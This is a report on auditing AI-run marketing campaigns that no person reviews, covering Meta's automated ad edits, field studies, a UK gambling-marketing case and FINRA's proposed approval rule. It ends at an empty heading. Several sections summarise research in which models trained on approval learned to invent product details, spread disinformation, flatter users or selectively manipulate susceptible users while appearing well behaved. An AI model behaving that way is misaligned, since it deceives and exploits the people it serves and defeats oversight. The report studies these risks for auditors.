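# Auditing AI-run marketing campaigns when no human reviews individual messages

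## What is a marketing campaign in which nobody reads the messages?

A marketing campaign is a planned series of messages that a business sends or shows to possible customers. For most of the history of advertising, campaigns used few different messages. A copywriter wrote an advertisement or a letter, a manager or lawyer approved it, and thousands or millions of people saw the same words. Software can now write many versions of a message, choose who gets which one, and change both as responses come in. In an AI-run campaign, software does all of this and no person reads each message before it goes out.

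In such a campaign, people still set the goal and the budget, write the instructions and choose the limits. But if a customer later complains of a false promise, it may be that no employee ever saw it. Auditing the campaign means finding out, mostly after the event, which messages went to whom and whether they did harm.

### The campaign loop

Suppose a shop wants to sell a new running shoe. It supplies photographs, a description and a price, sets online purchases as the goal, and budgets $200 a day. The *generator*, an AI model together with its instructions and data, then writes the *variants*, which are versions of the message, each for one person or a small group. One variant stresses cushioning, another the colour. Ten headlines, five pictures and three closing lines make 150 different ads. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026), a guide to the automated advertising tools of Meta, the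 owner of Facebook and Instagram, reports that Meta offered automatic testing of up to 150 combinations as early as August 2022.

A targeting system picks the recipients. The shop may ask for women aged 30 to 50, but under Meta's Advantage+ audience setting that request is only a suggestion. Rijo explains that the hard limits in practice are location and minimum age. Each time a user opens the app, one piece of software narrows tens of millions of candidate ads to a few thousand, and another ranks them. The outcome depends on the advertiser's bid, the predicted chance that this user will respond, and a quality score.

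The *optimiser* uses results to shift messages and spending towards whatever earns more clicks, sales or replies. If one variant sells 12 pairs of shoes per thousand viewers and another sells 20, the optimiser moves most of the next day's money to the second, and the generator may use that variant as the pattern for a new batch. A manager who read and approved everything on Monday may therefore have read very little of what is running on Friday. Because the optimiser measures response and not truth, a campaign can gradually become deceptive without anyone intending it.

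### Who can see the final text

How hard a campaign is to audit depends a good deal on who has a copy of the words the customer saw, and that differs between platform ads, email and text messages, and chat.

With platform ads, the advertiser uploads an ad and the platform displays it, sometimes after changing it. 8seneca's *Meta Is Changing Your Ads With AI* (2026), a company blog post retelling a Business Insider investigation, describes a Valentine's Day campaign that Abigail Hogue, a photographer and marketer, shot for a small shop called Quite Literally Books. About 12 hours after the ads went live, friends began sending her screenshots. Meta's software had garbled the text on the products and made the books look like knock-offs. Hogue switched off every AI enhancement, republished the ads and asked for a refund, which had not arrived by July 2026. Meta's support staff told her it was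 a "glitch". The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools* quotes a spokesperson's general answer to such complaints, which was that advertisers are responsible for reviewing what the AI produces. Hogue could not have reviewed the altered ads before launch because they did not exist yet.

In an interview about the case for Search Engine Journal's *AI Isn’t Killing Marketing Accountability, It’s Exposing Who Never Had It*, Guy Hanson of the email company Validity proposed either locking the approved files against automatic changes or comparing the live ads with those files within 24 hours of launch. Either would have been an improvement, but a comparison at the 24-hour mark would have come half a day after the screenshots.

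The outdoor retailer REI had a similar experience in June 2026. Meta's software added a second set of handlebars to a photograph of a bicycle, and the ad ran for about a week before public ridicule led REI to remove it. REI said that Meta had enrolled it in the tool automatically (PPC Land, 2026). A wrong price is harder to notice than an error that looks ridiculous. In November 2026, *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) described how Meta's tools could copy discounts from a shop's website into its ads even when the shop had turned promotions off in the original ad. It took a marketing adviser, Bram Van der Hallen, to notice this, and the setting that prevents it is in a different part of Meta's system.

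Since 30 October 2026, Meta's terms have made advertisers "solely responsible" for whatever its AI features create or change, even when Meta itself turned those features on (Rijo, 2026, *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*). The earlier terms tied that responsibility to the advertiser's choice to use the tools.

Email and text messages are easier to audit, at least in principle, because the sender's own system or a contractor's composes each one. The firm can therefore keep an exact copy of every variant if it sets up its records that way. But the copy may differ from what the customer reads, because some mailbox providers now use AI to summarise incoming mail. Hanson raised the case of a recipient who acts on a summary that gets the offer wrong. He knew of no lawsuit that had tested who would be liable.

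In chat, a message exists only within a conversation. If a customer asks a shop's AI assistant whether a shoe is suitable for someone with a bad knee, the reply may be a health claim that no copywriter drafted. Nobody could have approved the reply beforehand, because it depends on what the customer typed. A record survives only if the shop, the assistant's supplier or the customer saves the conversation, and a single sentence from it may mean little without the customer's question.

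### How far automation had gone by late 2026

In 2025, Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Aims To Fully Automate Advertising With AI By 2026*, a Reuters story based on Wall Street Journal reporting, described what Meta planned to offer by the end of 2026. A brand would supply a product image and a budget, and Meta's software would generate the picture, video and text, choose the audience and suggest how much to spend. Different users would see different versions of the same ad in real time, based on factors such as location.

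Meta has delivered much of this. Advantage+ already chooses the audience and placement and distributes the budget, and by 2025 it had become the default setup for sales, leads and app campaigns. In June 2026 Meta announced what it called an "end-to-end" suite, for which advertisers need to provide only context and guidance (Hale, *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*, 2026). In October it added AI agents to Ads Manager, the program in which advertisers set up campaigns, and widened its links to outside AI tools (Engage, *Meta porta gli agenti AI in Ads Manager*, 2026). An agent here is software that carries out a series of steps on a plain-language instruction.

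Other parts of the plan were less complete. *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026* (Hutchinson, 2026) listed importing tools, creative insights and better conversational guidance as features that Meta was still testing in October. In Rijo's description from September, the advertiser still supplies finished assets as well as the goal and the money. Meta's software makes variations of those assets and selects which one each user sees. There is much less public evidence that it composes a new ad for each viewer on the spot, the part of the plan that would make an audit hardest.

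Google's Performance Max tool, which runs one campaign across Google's services, also crops and rewrites ads automatically, though advertisers told Business Insider that it had mostly avoided failures as bad as Meta's. Google has also introduced an agent that works across its advertising, analytics, shopping-catalogue and marketing products. Such an agent could change a budget, a product listing and an ad in one session, and an auditor would then need records from several Google products to work out why a customer saw a particular offer.

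Advertisers can refuse some of this, but doing so takes effort. In Marketing Brew's *Meta's AI push has made its way into ad creative* (2026), a Meta spokesperson said that the company's tests of AI-made ads use a small share of impressions (single showings of an ad) and that advertisers can opt out at any time. In the same article, the agency Formada Social complained that features it had disabled came back on when it duplicated an approved ad. The clothing brand Snag Tights said it had opted out of everything it could find but still saw altered ads until it asked Meta to turn off the testing for its account. These complaints from a few dissatisfied customers do not show how common the problem is among Meta's millions of advertisers.

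The marketing emails that most resemble an AI-run campaign are those triggered by a customer's behaviour, such as a reminder about an abandoned basket. Hanson put these at roughly 5% of the emails a typical program sends and 41% of its email revenue, which gives firms a strong reason to automate more.

### What field studies have measured

Some of the best evidence on machine-written marketing comes from Wine Access, an online wine retailer that emails about 27,500 subscribers twice a day, each time about a single bottle. Three salaried writers, who together cost $375,000 a year, normally produce the newsletter. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu of the University of Chicago ran three randomised trials there, each lasting about two weeks. According to Chicago Booth's *AI Is Coming for the Marketing Department*, customers received newsletters written by the staff writers or by a language model,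 model drafts edited by a person, or no newsletter. For the first two trials, the researchers used a model trained on the retailer's most successful emails from a five-year period. For the third trial, they used Anthropic's Claude with only a simple prompt.

All three kinds of newsletter earned far more than sending nothing. Their profits were generally indistinguishable, except that Claude's newsletters did somewhat better than the staff's, with a projected profit of $5.5 million a year on the featured bottles against $5 million. Full automation would cut writing costs by 90% with the trained model and 83% with Claude. Having a person edit the drafts would reduce those savings to 83% and 75%. On a bill of $375,000, the editor would therefore cost about $26,000 to $30,000 a year, which is cheap for a company that sends everyone the same text.

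The trials did not, however, test unread messages. The third trial's registration, *LLMs and e-mail marketing Follow-up Study II* (Dubé and Xu, 2025), provides for an independent human fact-checker in every group. (It also lists three groups of 9,000 customers and omits the no-newsletter group in Chicago Booth's account.) A group sent two newsletters a day for 14 days received 28 texts, which one person can easily check. If the model had tailored every email to its recipient, the fact-checker would have had 252,000 texts to check for that group, 28 for each of the 9,000 customers.

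In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (International Conference on Web and Social Media, ICWSM, 2026), El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues had three language models write 780 ads for newspaper articles, 720 of them tailored to women, men, young adults or older adults. They chose the best ads for one travel article and read each one before running it on Meta's platforms in the United Kingdom.

In the first experiment, each demographic group saw five versions: a picture without text, a general text, and three that tailored the tone, the themes or the choice of details. Each version ran for three days on €20 a day and reached between 482 and 816 people. None of the three kinds of tailoring significantly raised the overall share of viewers who liked, shared, commented on or saved the ad, and tailoring the tone significantly reduced it among older adults. I would not take these results as proof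 that personalisation cannot work, because the samples are small, the models date from 2024, and the comparison is not a true randomised experiment, since Meta's testing tool still chooses who sees each ad within a group.

The second experiment was a survey of 800 people, in which men, women and young adults most often preferred the general text. In the third, El Fraihi and colleagues ran 30 identical copies of each ad for 12 hours, without targeting by age or sex, to measure whom Meta's system would show them to. The picture without text went to an audience that was 62.7% male. Adding text in a tone tailored to women lowered the male share to 54.4%. Text that picked out details likely to appeal to 18-to-24-year-olds raised their share from 40.9% to 49.1%. For people over 55, two of the three kinds of tailoring instead cut their share from 14.1% to about 8%. The wording of an ad therefore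 helps determine who sees it, even when the advertiser doesn't target a particular audience. An auditor who has every text but no delivery records would miss this effect.

### Terms for checking a campaign

An *audit* is a systematic check of a campaign against a stated standard, with a record of how the checker reached the result. For the running-shoe shop, an outside firm might sample 500 of last month's emails and compare every price in them with the price list.

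*Pre-use approval* requires a qualified person to approve a communication before it goes out. For example, a compliance officer signs off an investment brochure before any client receives it. *Post-hoc review* means checking messages after the campaign has sent or shown them. The shop does this when an employee opens the live ads the morning after launch and compares them with the uploaded files.

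*Prevalence* is the share of messages sent that break a rule, or the share of views that go to such messages. If 40 of 20,000 emails contain a wrong price, the prevalence is 0.2%. The figure depends on whether one counts variants or views. One false ad among 100 variants is 1% of the variants, but it may account for 30% of the views if the optimiser shows it more often than the others.

*Harmful targeting* is harm caused by who receives a message or who is left out, regardless of the wording. A betting company's accurate offer of a free bet may still do harm if the software sends it mainly to people who are trying to stop gambling.

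## What harm can such a campaign do that reading one message would not reveal?

On a Friday evening a betting company emails two customers a £10 free bet that expires at midnight, with the terms stated correctly. The first customer, who bets a few pounds on football most weekends, uses the free bet, loses it and goes to bed. The second has spent this month's wages on the company's casino games and borrowed to keep playing. She had stayed away for four days, but the email brings her back, and by morning she has deposited another £600. A compliance officer who read the email beforehand would have rightly found nothing wrong with the wording and approved it.

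### Four harms and the evidence each one needs

An auditor can detect some harms from the text of one message. If an email promised £10 and the company credited £5, an auditor could find the fault by comparing it with the terms of the offer, without knowing who received it. Ordinary copy approval works this way, and it works well for false prices, banned health claims and missing warnings.

The Friday email is lawful but likely to hurt the person who receives it. To find it, an auditor needs both the text and facts about the recipient. Sometimes those facts are easy to get. In 2023 Britain's Gambling Commission fined the bookmaker Paddy Power £490,000 for sending a promotional notification to customers who had signed up to exclude themselves from gambling, according to The Guardian's *UK betting giants under fire for ads targeting at-risk gamblers* (2025). Comparing the list of recipients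 with the list of exclusions would have caught that. The woman in the example has told nobody about her gambling problem, so an auditor would have to infer it from her deposits and hours of play, and such inferences are sometimes wrong.

An auditor can detect unequal treatment of groups only by comparing many messages. Suppose a lender's software offers men a loan at 6% and women with the same income and credit history a loan at 8%. Each email is accurate, and neither customer has a reason to complain because neither sees the other's offer. If the software never shows the loan to women, there is no message to them for an auditor to read. This can happen without anyone intending it. In field tests by El Fraihi and colleagues, changing an ad's wording was enough to alter the mix of men and women who saw it. The later section on discriminatory targeting addresses how large a gap must be to count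 as evidence. Both this harm and the one in the Friday email example are forms of harmful targeting.

A campaign can also put pressure on a customer that builds up over many messages. One free bet a month is unremarkable, but three offers a day may be very hard to resist if they arrive at the hours when she usually plays and a larger one follows whenever she stays away. To see this pressure, the auditor has to put every message sent to her in chronological order, along with what she did in between. Prevalence won't reveal it, since the share of messages that are harmful on their own may be zero, and a random sample of the company's emails would rarely include more than one of hers.

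### RTM v Bonne Terre

The woman in the example is invented, but the English courts have spent two years on a similar case. The claimant, whom the courts call RTM to protect his identity, was a problem gambler who used Sky Betting and Gaming (SBG), an online betting business. Bonne Terre is one of the companies behind it. This happened in 2017 and 2018, before firms had language models to write their emails, but software already chose who got which offer.

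Computer Weekly's *High Court* reports that SBG held about 500 data points on each customer's behaviour at any one time and updated them continuously. Outside companies supplied more data. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* reports that the firm used the data to group customers for marketing and to build "propensity models", algorithms that predict what a customer will do next. RTM's lawyer, Ravi Naik, said the data points included a customer's favourite time of day for gambling. The files RTM eventually obtained about himself filled more than 2,400 spreadsheets.

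Over two years, SBG sent one gambler at least 1,389 marketing emails offering free bets and prizes, The Guardian reported. Bailiwick Express' *Alderney linked company used parasitic practices to exploit problem gambler* reported that SBG's software selected him for 114 email campaigns in August 2018 alone. Some offers had to be taken up quickly. He was receptive to marketing even while playing, and he lost £46,000.

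SBG had a safeguard that was supposed to stop marketing to high-risk customers, but it never stopped the marketing to RTM. The spending levels that triggered it were too high for him to reach, even when he was betting more than he had. For example, if the trigger were £5,000 a month, someone who earned £1,800 a month and lost all of it would never set it off. SBG's marketing models had classed RTM as a "high-value" customer, and its own witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be the ones most at risk. An auditor who checked only that the safeguard worked as designed would have passed it, because the fault was in the design. Finding that fault required comparing one customer's losses with his income.

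In January 2025 the High Court ruled in RTM's favour. The case was about consent rather than any false statement in an email. Under data-protection law, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. RTM had clicked the buttons that SBG put in front of him, but Mrs Justice Collins Rice also considered what he had understood, how free his choice had been, and what evidence SBG had of his consent. UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025) reports that she found he had clicked without thinking, did not know that SBG was using his behaviour to target marketing at him, and had a gambling problem that impaired his ability to choose. She therefore held the marketing unlawful, though she said the case was finely balanced and confined the ruling to its facts. Flutter, which bought SBG in 2020, rejected the judgment and said it had changed its controls significantly since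 the years at issue.

SBG appealed and won on all five grounds. In *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), Lord Justice Warby held in the Court of Appeal that the test of consent is objective. A company must show that the customer gave an outward sign of agreement, such as ticking a box, and that the way it asked and the information it gave made that sign free, specific, informed and unambiguous. The customer's state of mind does not matter. If it did, Warby reasoned, no company could design a system that complied, because any customer might have an addiction the company could not know about. He also rejected a compromise, proposed by SBG and the data-protection regulator, under which consent could fail if the company knew or ought to have known of the addiction.

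The High Court had linked the emails to cookies, the small files websites use to recognise a user's device. But the Court of Appeal found no evidence that SBG had used cookie data for the emails. SBG had built its customer profiles mainly from its own records of who bet what and when. A privacy audit limited to tracking technology would have missed the most important data, and nearly every business keeps similar transaction records.

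Warby did leave another argument open, suggesting that it might be unfair to process someone's data when the company knew or should have known that the person's power to choose was compromised. SBG's counsel had accepted that a gambling firm cannot rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis other than consent, to market to someone it has reason to know is a problem gambler. RTM's claims of unfairness are still undecided. On 28 September 2026 the Supreme Court gave him permission for part of a further appeal. The UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) lists whether consent is purely objective among the issues he raised. No court has yet decided how much of his loss the emails caused.

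It may be hard to prove what a firm "should have known." Evans (2026) reports in *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* that a November 2026 ruling in the Luke Ashton case narrowed when an operator counts as having known about a customer's disorder. That ruling concerned negligence, a separate branch of law.

### How an optimiser finds people nobody told it to look for

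The Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, reprimanded SBG in 2024 over its use of advertising cookies in early 2023. It found no evidence that the firm had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers. That finding is believable but less reassuring than it sounds, because an optimiser can end up targeting them without anyone intending it.

Suppose a company sends a free-bet email to 100,000 customers, of whom 2,000 have a gambling problem. The email brings in an average of £10 from each of those 2,000 and 50p from each of the others, so 2% of the customers supply £20,000 of the £69,000 total, or 29%. If each email costs the company £1 in free bets, the company loses 50p on each ordinary customer and makes £9 on each customer with a gambling problem. An optimiser set to maximise profit will stop emailing the ordinary customers and email those with a gambling problem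 as often as they respond.

Nobody asked the software to target problem gamblers, but large deposits, late-night sessions and fast replies to offers pick out much the same people. An instruction not to market to problem gamblers therefore achieves little if no field in the database identifies them. To the manager, the campaign looks well targeted because it has become more profitable while sending fewer emails.

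This example keeps the text fixed and changes only the recipients. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University studied what happens to the text. They had two small open language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Another language model played a range of audience personas, each of which read competing texts, commented on them and chose the one it preferred. El and Zou then trained the writing models on the winning texts, and in one version on the audience's comments as well. They tested the trained models against the originals and used a language model to check the new texts for deception.

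| What the audience rewarded | Gain | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Votes | 4.9% | Disinformation, by 22.3%; populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media engagement | 7.5% | Disinformation, by 188.6%; encouragement of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

The paper's headline figures are increases relative to each model's starting point, so a 188.6% rise means almost three times as much of something that may have been uncommon to begin with. The models had instructions throughout to stay faithful to the facts.

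In one of the sales examples, a trained model advertised a product as made of silicone, although the description did not mention silicone. This drift came about because the audience rewarded pitches that sounded concrete, whether or not the details were true, and training on the winning pitches reinforced true and invented details alike. This kind of harm is the easiest to audit, because a person or program could catch the invented detail by checking that single message against the product description.

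But a simulated audience is a weak substitute for customers. The personas chose between texts, but they did not spend money, return a product that turned out not to be silicone, or stop trusting the brand. A language model also processes every word, whereas a person scrolling on a phone may take in a picture and half a headline. In El Fraihi and colleagues' tests, tailored text had no significant overall effect on real Facebook and Instagram users. The 6.3% gain and the deception that came with it may therefore be larger or smaller with real buyers.

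Real customers would react against some false claims, but the optimiser can correct for this only if their reaction appears in its data. A system that measures success by clicks gets no signal when a customer returns a product three weeks later. The mechanism El and Zou describe is plausible for any campaign with a short-term measure of success, even if the effects differ in size from those in the table.

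### Manipulating only the people who are susceptible

An earlier experiment is more worrying for auditors, because the misconduct was selective. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model to earn approval from simulated users, in settings that included help with bookings and therapy-like conversations. The model learned to manipulate and deceive when that won approval. In some runs only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, and the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving acceptably with everyone else.

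An auditor who read 50 of those conversations at random would on average find one with a susceptible user, and the other 49 would suggest a well-behaved system. Williams and colleagues also found that standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the problem. Further safety training helped in some settings, as did using a second model to filter out bad examples during training. In other settings these measures backfired, and the remaining manipulation was sometimes subtler.

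The experiment used a 2024 model with a few billion parameters, which is now dated, and the researchers decided in advance which simulated users would be susceptible and how they would show it. But part of what it found soon appeared in a similar form among real users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. OpenAI launched the update after good results in automated evaluations and a trial with a small group of users, although some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off.

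That episode supports the claim that training on approval can produce behaviour nobody wanted, at the scale of a real product. It is weak evidence about the 2%, because the flattery was broad enough for the public to notice within days. El and Zou's models also wrote for a general audience. Neither case involved a commercial system that learned to single out susceptible customers through what it wrote to them. RTM's case is closer, but there the selection was in the choice of recipients and offers, and his own losses made him stand out.

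### Advertising that the reader does not recognise

In all the cases so far, the customer knew that the message was marketing. When an AI assistant answers a question, the commercial influence may be inside the answer. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) reviews experiments in which readers often failed to notice ads embedded in a chatbot's replies. In some of these studies, readers rated such replies at least as helpful as ad-free ones.

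As of May 2026, the companies behind the big assistants that carried ads did not openly sell this. Their published policies described labelled ads, kept visibly apart from the answer. Academic researchers, however, had proposed auctions in which advertisers bid to influence individual passages or even single words of a reply.

Qiu and Mei sort the ways an assistant could influence a user into four levels. The most visible is naming a product. The next is framing a subject in a way that favours a type of product, for instance by answering a question about knee pain mainly in terms of footwear. The third is steering the user towards an action, such as opening a particular shop's checkout. The deepest is gradually changing what the user wants over many conversations. Software is already highly accurate at detecting product mentions inserted into generated text, but the evidence for this covers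 only the first level.

Their definition of influence explains why reading the answer is not enough. Let x be a product, u the user's preferences and c the context, such as the question asked. Let π stand for the commercial intervention, which might be a hidden instruction to favour a sponsor. The influence is then

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

The influence of an intervention is the probability that the assistant recommends the product, or that the user selects it, with the intervention in place, minus the same probability without it. If an assistant recommends a certain running shoe in 30% of its answers to a question when the sponsor pays, and in 18% when nobody pays, the influence is 12 percentage points. Every one of those answers may be true and reasonable. An auditor can find the difference only by running the system many times both with and without the sponsorship, and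 an outsider usually cannot run it without the sponsorship.

To detect framing and steering, the auditor has to compare many answers, as with unequal treatment of groups, but against those of an assistant that has no sponsor. To detect a slow change in preferences, the auditor also needs one person's whole history and some idea of what that person would have come to want anyway, which no one has a good method for estimating.

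A campaign can influence an AI assistant without involving its owner. Qiu and Mei cite work on AI shopping agents, which choose products on a customer's behalf. In that work, sellers shifted market share by changing their product descriptions. An optimiser could make such changes continuously. The customer might then never receive a message from the seller, and the text to audit would be a product page written to influence another company's software.

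## What does the law require when no person approves each message?

Most advertising law applies whether or not anyone read a message before it was sent. It forbids certain results, such as a false price, and leaves businesses to work out how to avoid them. One exception is the rule that American securities firms must have a qualified person approve much of their marketing in advance. Their regulator now proposes to relax that rule, partly because software has begun to write the messages.

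### Approval before use under FINRA's Rule 2210

A broker-dealer is a firm that buys and sells securities for customers or for itself. Nearly all U.S. broker-dealers that deal with the public belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private regulator overseen by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA's Rule 2210 sorts a firm's written communications by who receives them. As FINRA (2026) explains in Regulatory Notice 26-14, a *retail communication* goes to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days, and *correspondence* goes to 25 or fewer. A third category covers messages sent only to institutional investors, such as pension funds.

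A *registered principal*, a supervisor with a FINRA qualification, must approve each retail communication before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. The main exceptions are posts in interactive online forums and communications that neither make a recommendation nor promote the firm's products or services. For those, as for correspondence, the firm can choose a more flexible method of supervision, such as checking a selection afterwards. Under the content standards, everything the firm sends must be fair and balanced, and nothing may be false, exaggerated or misleading.

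The 25-recipient threshold made sense when a person had to write each different letter. A brochure for 40,000 people could mislead far more clients than an adviser's note to one, so it warranted a second reader. But a generator can now write a different email about the same bond fund to each of 40,000 customers. On a literal reading, each email is correspondence because it goes to one person, so no principal has to approve any of them. The most tailored messages would then get the least supervision, which can hardly be the rule's purpose.

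On another reading, the 40,000 emails are versions of a single retail communication, which a principal must approve. Reading them all at a minute each would take one person about 17 working weeks. Approving the template and the generator's instructions would take an afternoon, but the principal would not have seen the words customers received.

An optimiser makes the distinction even harder to apply. It might send one variant to 20 customers on the first of the month, find that it sells, and send it to 500 more on the tenth. The variant looked like correspondence at first, but it has now reached 520 people within 30 days, so it is a retail communication and needed approval before its first use. To comply, the firm would have to make the optimiser limit every variant to 25 recipients until a principal had approved it. Even that limit would be easy to evade, deliberately or by accident, because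 no single text would cross the threshold if the generator changed the closing line after every 25 recipients.

Chatbots raise the same problem. *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (Plyler, 2025), a summary of FINRA's annual oversight report, explains that a chatbot's output may fall into any of the three categories, depending on its audience and distribution. Each category has its own review and retention duties, so a firm may not find out which duties applied to a reply until after the customer has read it.

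### What Notice 26-14 would change

On 9 July 2026 FINRA proposed to stop requiring a principal to approve every retail communication. Each firm would instead write procedures, suited to its business, size and structure, that determine which categories of communication need approval before use. The procedures would have to be "reasonably designed" to make communications meet the content standards. A principal would still have to review research reports for retail customers before first use. FINRA took most of the new standard from its existing rule for institutional communications, which was designed for marketing to professionals.

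The proposal is not in force. Comments closed on 11 September 2026, and *FINRA Seeks to Modernize Rule 2210* (Connors, Leon and colleagues, 2026) lists the steps that remained: SEC review, possible revision, approval and an implementation date. By early December FINRA had apparently not yet filed the proposal with the SEC, so principals must still approve retail communications.

In deciding what needs approval, a firm would have to consider at least these eight factors:

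1. how complex the product is, and how well the firm or its representative knows it
2. the qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the communication, including people paid to contribute to it or endorse it
3. whether it recommends an investment or promotes what the firm sells
4. whether it promotes something offered through an affiliate or another outside company
5. whether it appears tailored to a particular audience or person
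6. whether it contains performance data, rankings or comparisons
7. the medium, and how the firm distributes it
8. any history of problems that the firm's or a regulator's reviews have found with the same products, services or methods.

FINRA attaches no weights to the factors, and no combination of them would automatically require approval. Some of them would hardly help in an AI-run campaign. All 40,000 bond-fund emails are tailored and promote a product, so neither factor can separate the risky ones from the rest. The firm could treat every email as high-risk, which would have the same effect as the present rule. Or it could sort them by features that vary, such as how complex the product is or whether the email makes a performance claim. Software can do this by searching each draft for percentages, fund rankings and the names of complicated products before it is sent.

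The tailoring factor's wording is also a weakness, because it refers to whether a communication *appears* tailored. The harm may lie in who receives a message, as with the betting company's Friday email. Suppose a broker-dealer's optimiser sent an accurate invitation to trade options mostly to customers who had been losing money and trading more often to win it back. The text would not look tailored, so the firm's procedures would catch it only if they defined tailoring by how the software chose recipients as well as by what it wrote.

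A firm that let some retail communications go out unapproved would instead have to train its staff in the procedures and document the training, use surveillance and follow-up to check that staff followed the procedures, and keep evidence of all this for FINRA to inspect. These duties fit human writers better than software, because the training is for "associated persons", meaning people who work for or with the firm, and a text generator is not one. For machine-written material, FINRA suggests that a firm may consider the qualifications of whoever supervises, validates or reviews the tool. FINRA also accepts AI as part of a firm's supervisory system if the firm vets, tests and monitors it.

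The notice is vaguer about surveillance. A firm could archive every email and read almost none of them, and FINRA sets no minimum share that someone must review. It also leaves unclear whether a firm must assess the risk of every message or may rely on a documented sample.

The content standards would not change, so a misleading email would still break the rule. A firm would remain fully responsible for what it sends, whether a person or a machine wrote it, but it would need different evidence that it had supervised properly. Firms can currently point to a principal's approval. Connors and colleagues, lawyers at Holland & Knight, warn that firms could no longer rely on this, because compliance would depend on a reasonable supervisory framework. Firms would gain flexibility but be less certain whether they complied.

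### The arguments over dropping approval

The main argument for the change is that principals have limited time. In *Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, Mannello, an advertising supervisor at the financial firm Osaic, complains that the present rule often requires the same review for communications with very different levels of risk. A principal who has to approve 50 invitations to a retirement seminar has less time to review the one pitch for a complex product. FINRA expects no material loss of investor protection but concedes that oversight of some communications may decrease.

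Nobody has tested that forecast, but approval already lets some faulty communications through. A principal must approve a communication before the firm files it, yet FINRA's reviewers found fault with 10% of required filings made after first use and 24% of those made before. A later section discusses these figures.

Sarthak Gupta (2026), who works on financial models and wrote in a personal capacity, goes further in *Sarthak Gupta Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*. He argues that when a model drafts ten thousand communications, reviewing any one of them "is theater", and that firms should instead supervise the model with the kind of testing that the next section describes. He supports the new standard only if it requires such testing, because he fears that firms will otherwise simply describe what they already do as risk-based.

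Auditors can learn a good deal about ten thousand emails by reading several hundred chosen at random, though Gupta is right that they would learn little from just one. Tests before launch also cannot cover every combination of text and recipient that an optimiser will later produce. Gupta himself would have people read the high-risk messages and a sample of the rest.

In *Jaime Arroyave Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, Arroyave argues that the problem starts before review, because nobody can review a message the firm failed to capture. He spent several years building and running the systems a broker-dealer uses to capture and archive its communications. Firms depend on outside vendors to collect messages from each platform. If a platform changes its software and the collection fails, the firm is liable, not the vendor. He thinks capture costs more than review and that FINRA's cost estimate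 largely leaves it out. The bookshop had the same problem when Meta's software altered its Valentine's Day ads.

Arroyave also asks who would decide whether a procedure is "reasonably designed": a FINRA examiner, the firm's compliance chief, its lawyers or its software supplier. He expects that, without worked examples, firms acting in good faith will build very different systems and learn what FINRA prefers during enforcement. That seems likely, since replacing a fixed requirement with a flexible one often causes this problem. FINRA could reduce it by publishing examples.

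The International Council for Derivative Trading objects to the factor on preparers' qualifications. The council issues professional credentials and acknowledges that it could profit from a rule that gave weight to them. ICFDT (2026) argues that firms will copy the factor into their manuals and then ignore it, because a supervisor has no good way to verify what an outside promoter claims about their own expertise. With machine-written text, there may be no individual author to assess. The council wants FINRA to apply the factor to the person who checked the system's output, and to have firms record that person's name. Recording the name would be useful whatever the council's interest, because it takes little effort and an auditor would know whom to ask.

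All four writers favour the proposal, and none of them represents investors. Investors' advocates and state regulators have objected to a separate change to Rule 2210 that would let broker-dealers show customers projections of future returns. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors against brokers, opposed an amended version of that change and regards such projections as inherently misleading in most circumstances. NASAA (2026), which represents state securities regulators, noted that FINRA's 2023 version had excluded most retail investors for fear that they would misread projections or rely on them too much. NASAA shared that fear and would not support the 2026 version, which included retail investors, without stronger protections in the text.

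The SEC has since approved changes on projections, as Almazora (2026) reports in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*. If it also approves Notice 26-14, a generator could write a customer a personal projection, within whatever conditions the projections rule sets, and no principal would have to see it unless the firm's own procedures required that. Performance data is one of the eight factors, so a careful firm would probably send such emails to a principal. NASAA is worried about the customers of careless firms, which might not.

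A year before Notice 26-14, NASAA (2025) warned FINRA about firms that adopt AI without fully understanding, vetting and testing it, because such systems can invent false information. NASAA was objecting to careless adoption rather than to risk-based supervision, and Gupta's conditions would address much of its concern.

They would not remove the problem of timing. If a principal rejects a brochure, no customer sees it, but when a firm finds a misleading email through surveillance, customers may already have bought. FINRA acknowledges the same problem in a smaller part of the proposal, under which firms would file certain fund comparisons within ten business days after first use instead of at least ten business days before. Investors might act on a misleading comparison before anyone corrected it, and FINRA's staff took an average of 15 business days in 2025 to review material already in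 use. FINRA considers the risk low for those comparisons. In an AI-run campaign, an optimiser could make a misleading variant the main one within 15 business days.

### The UK regulator on agents and responsibility

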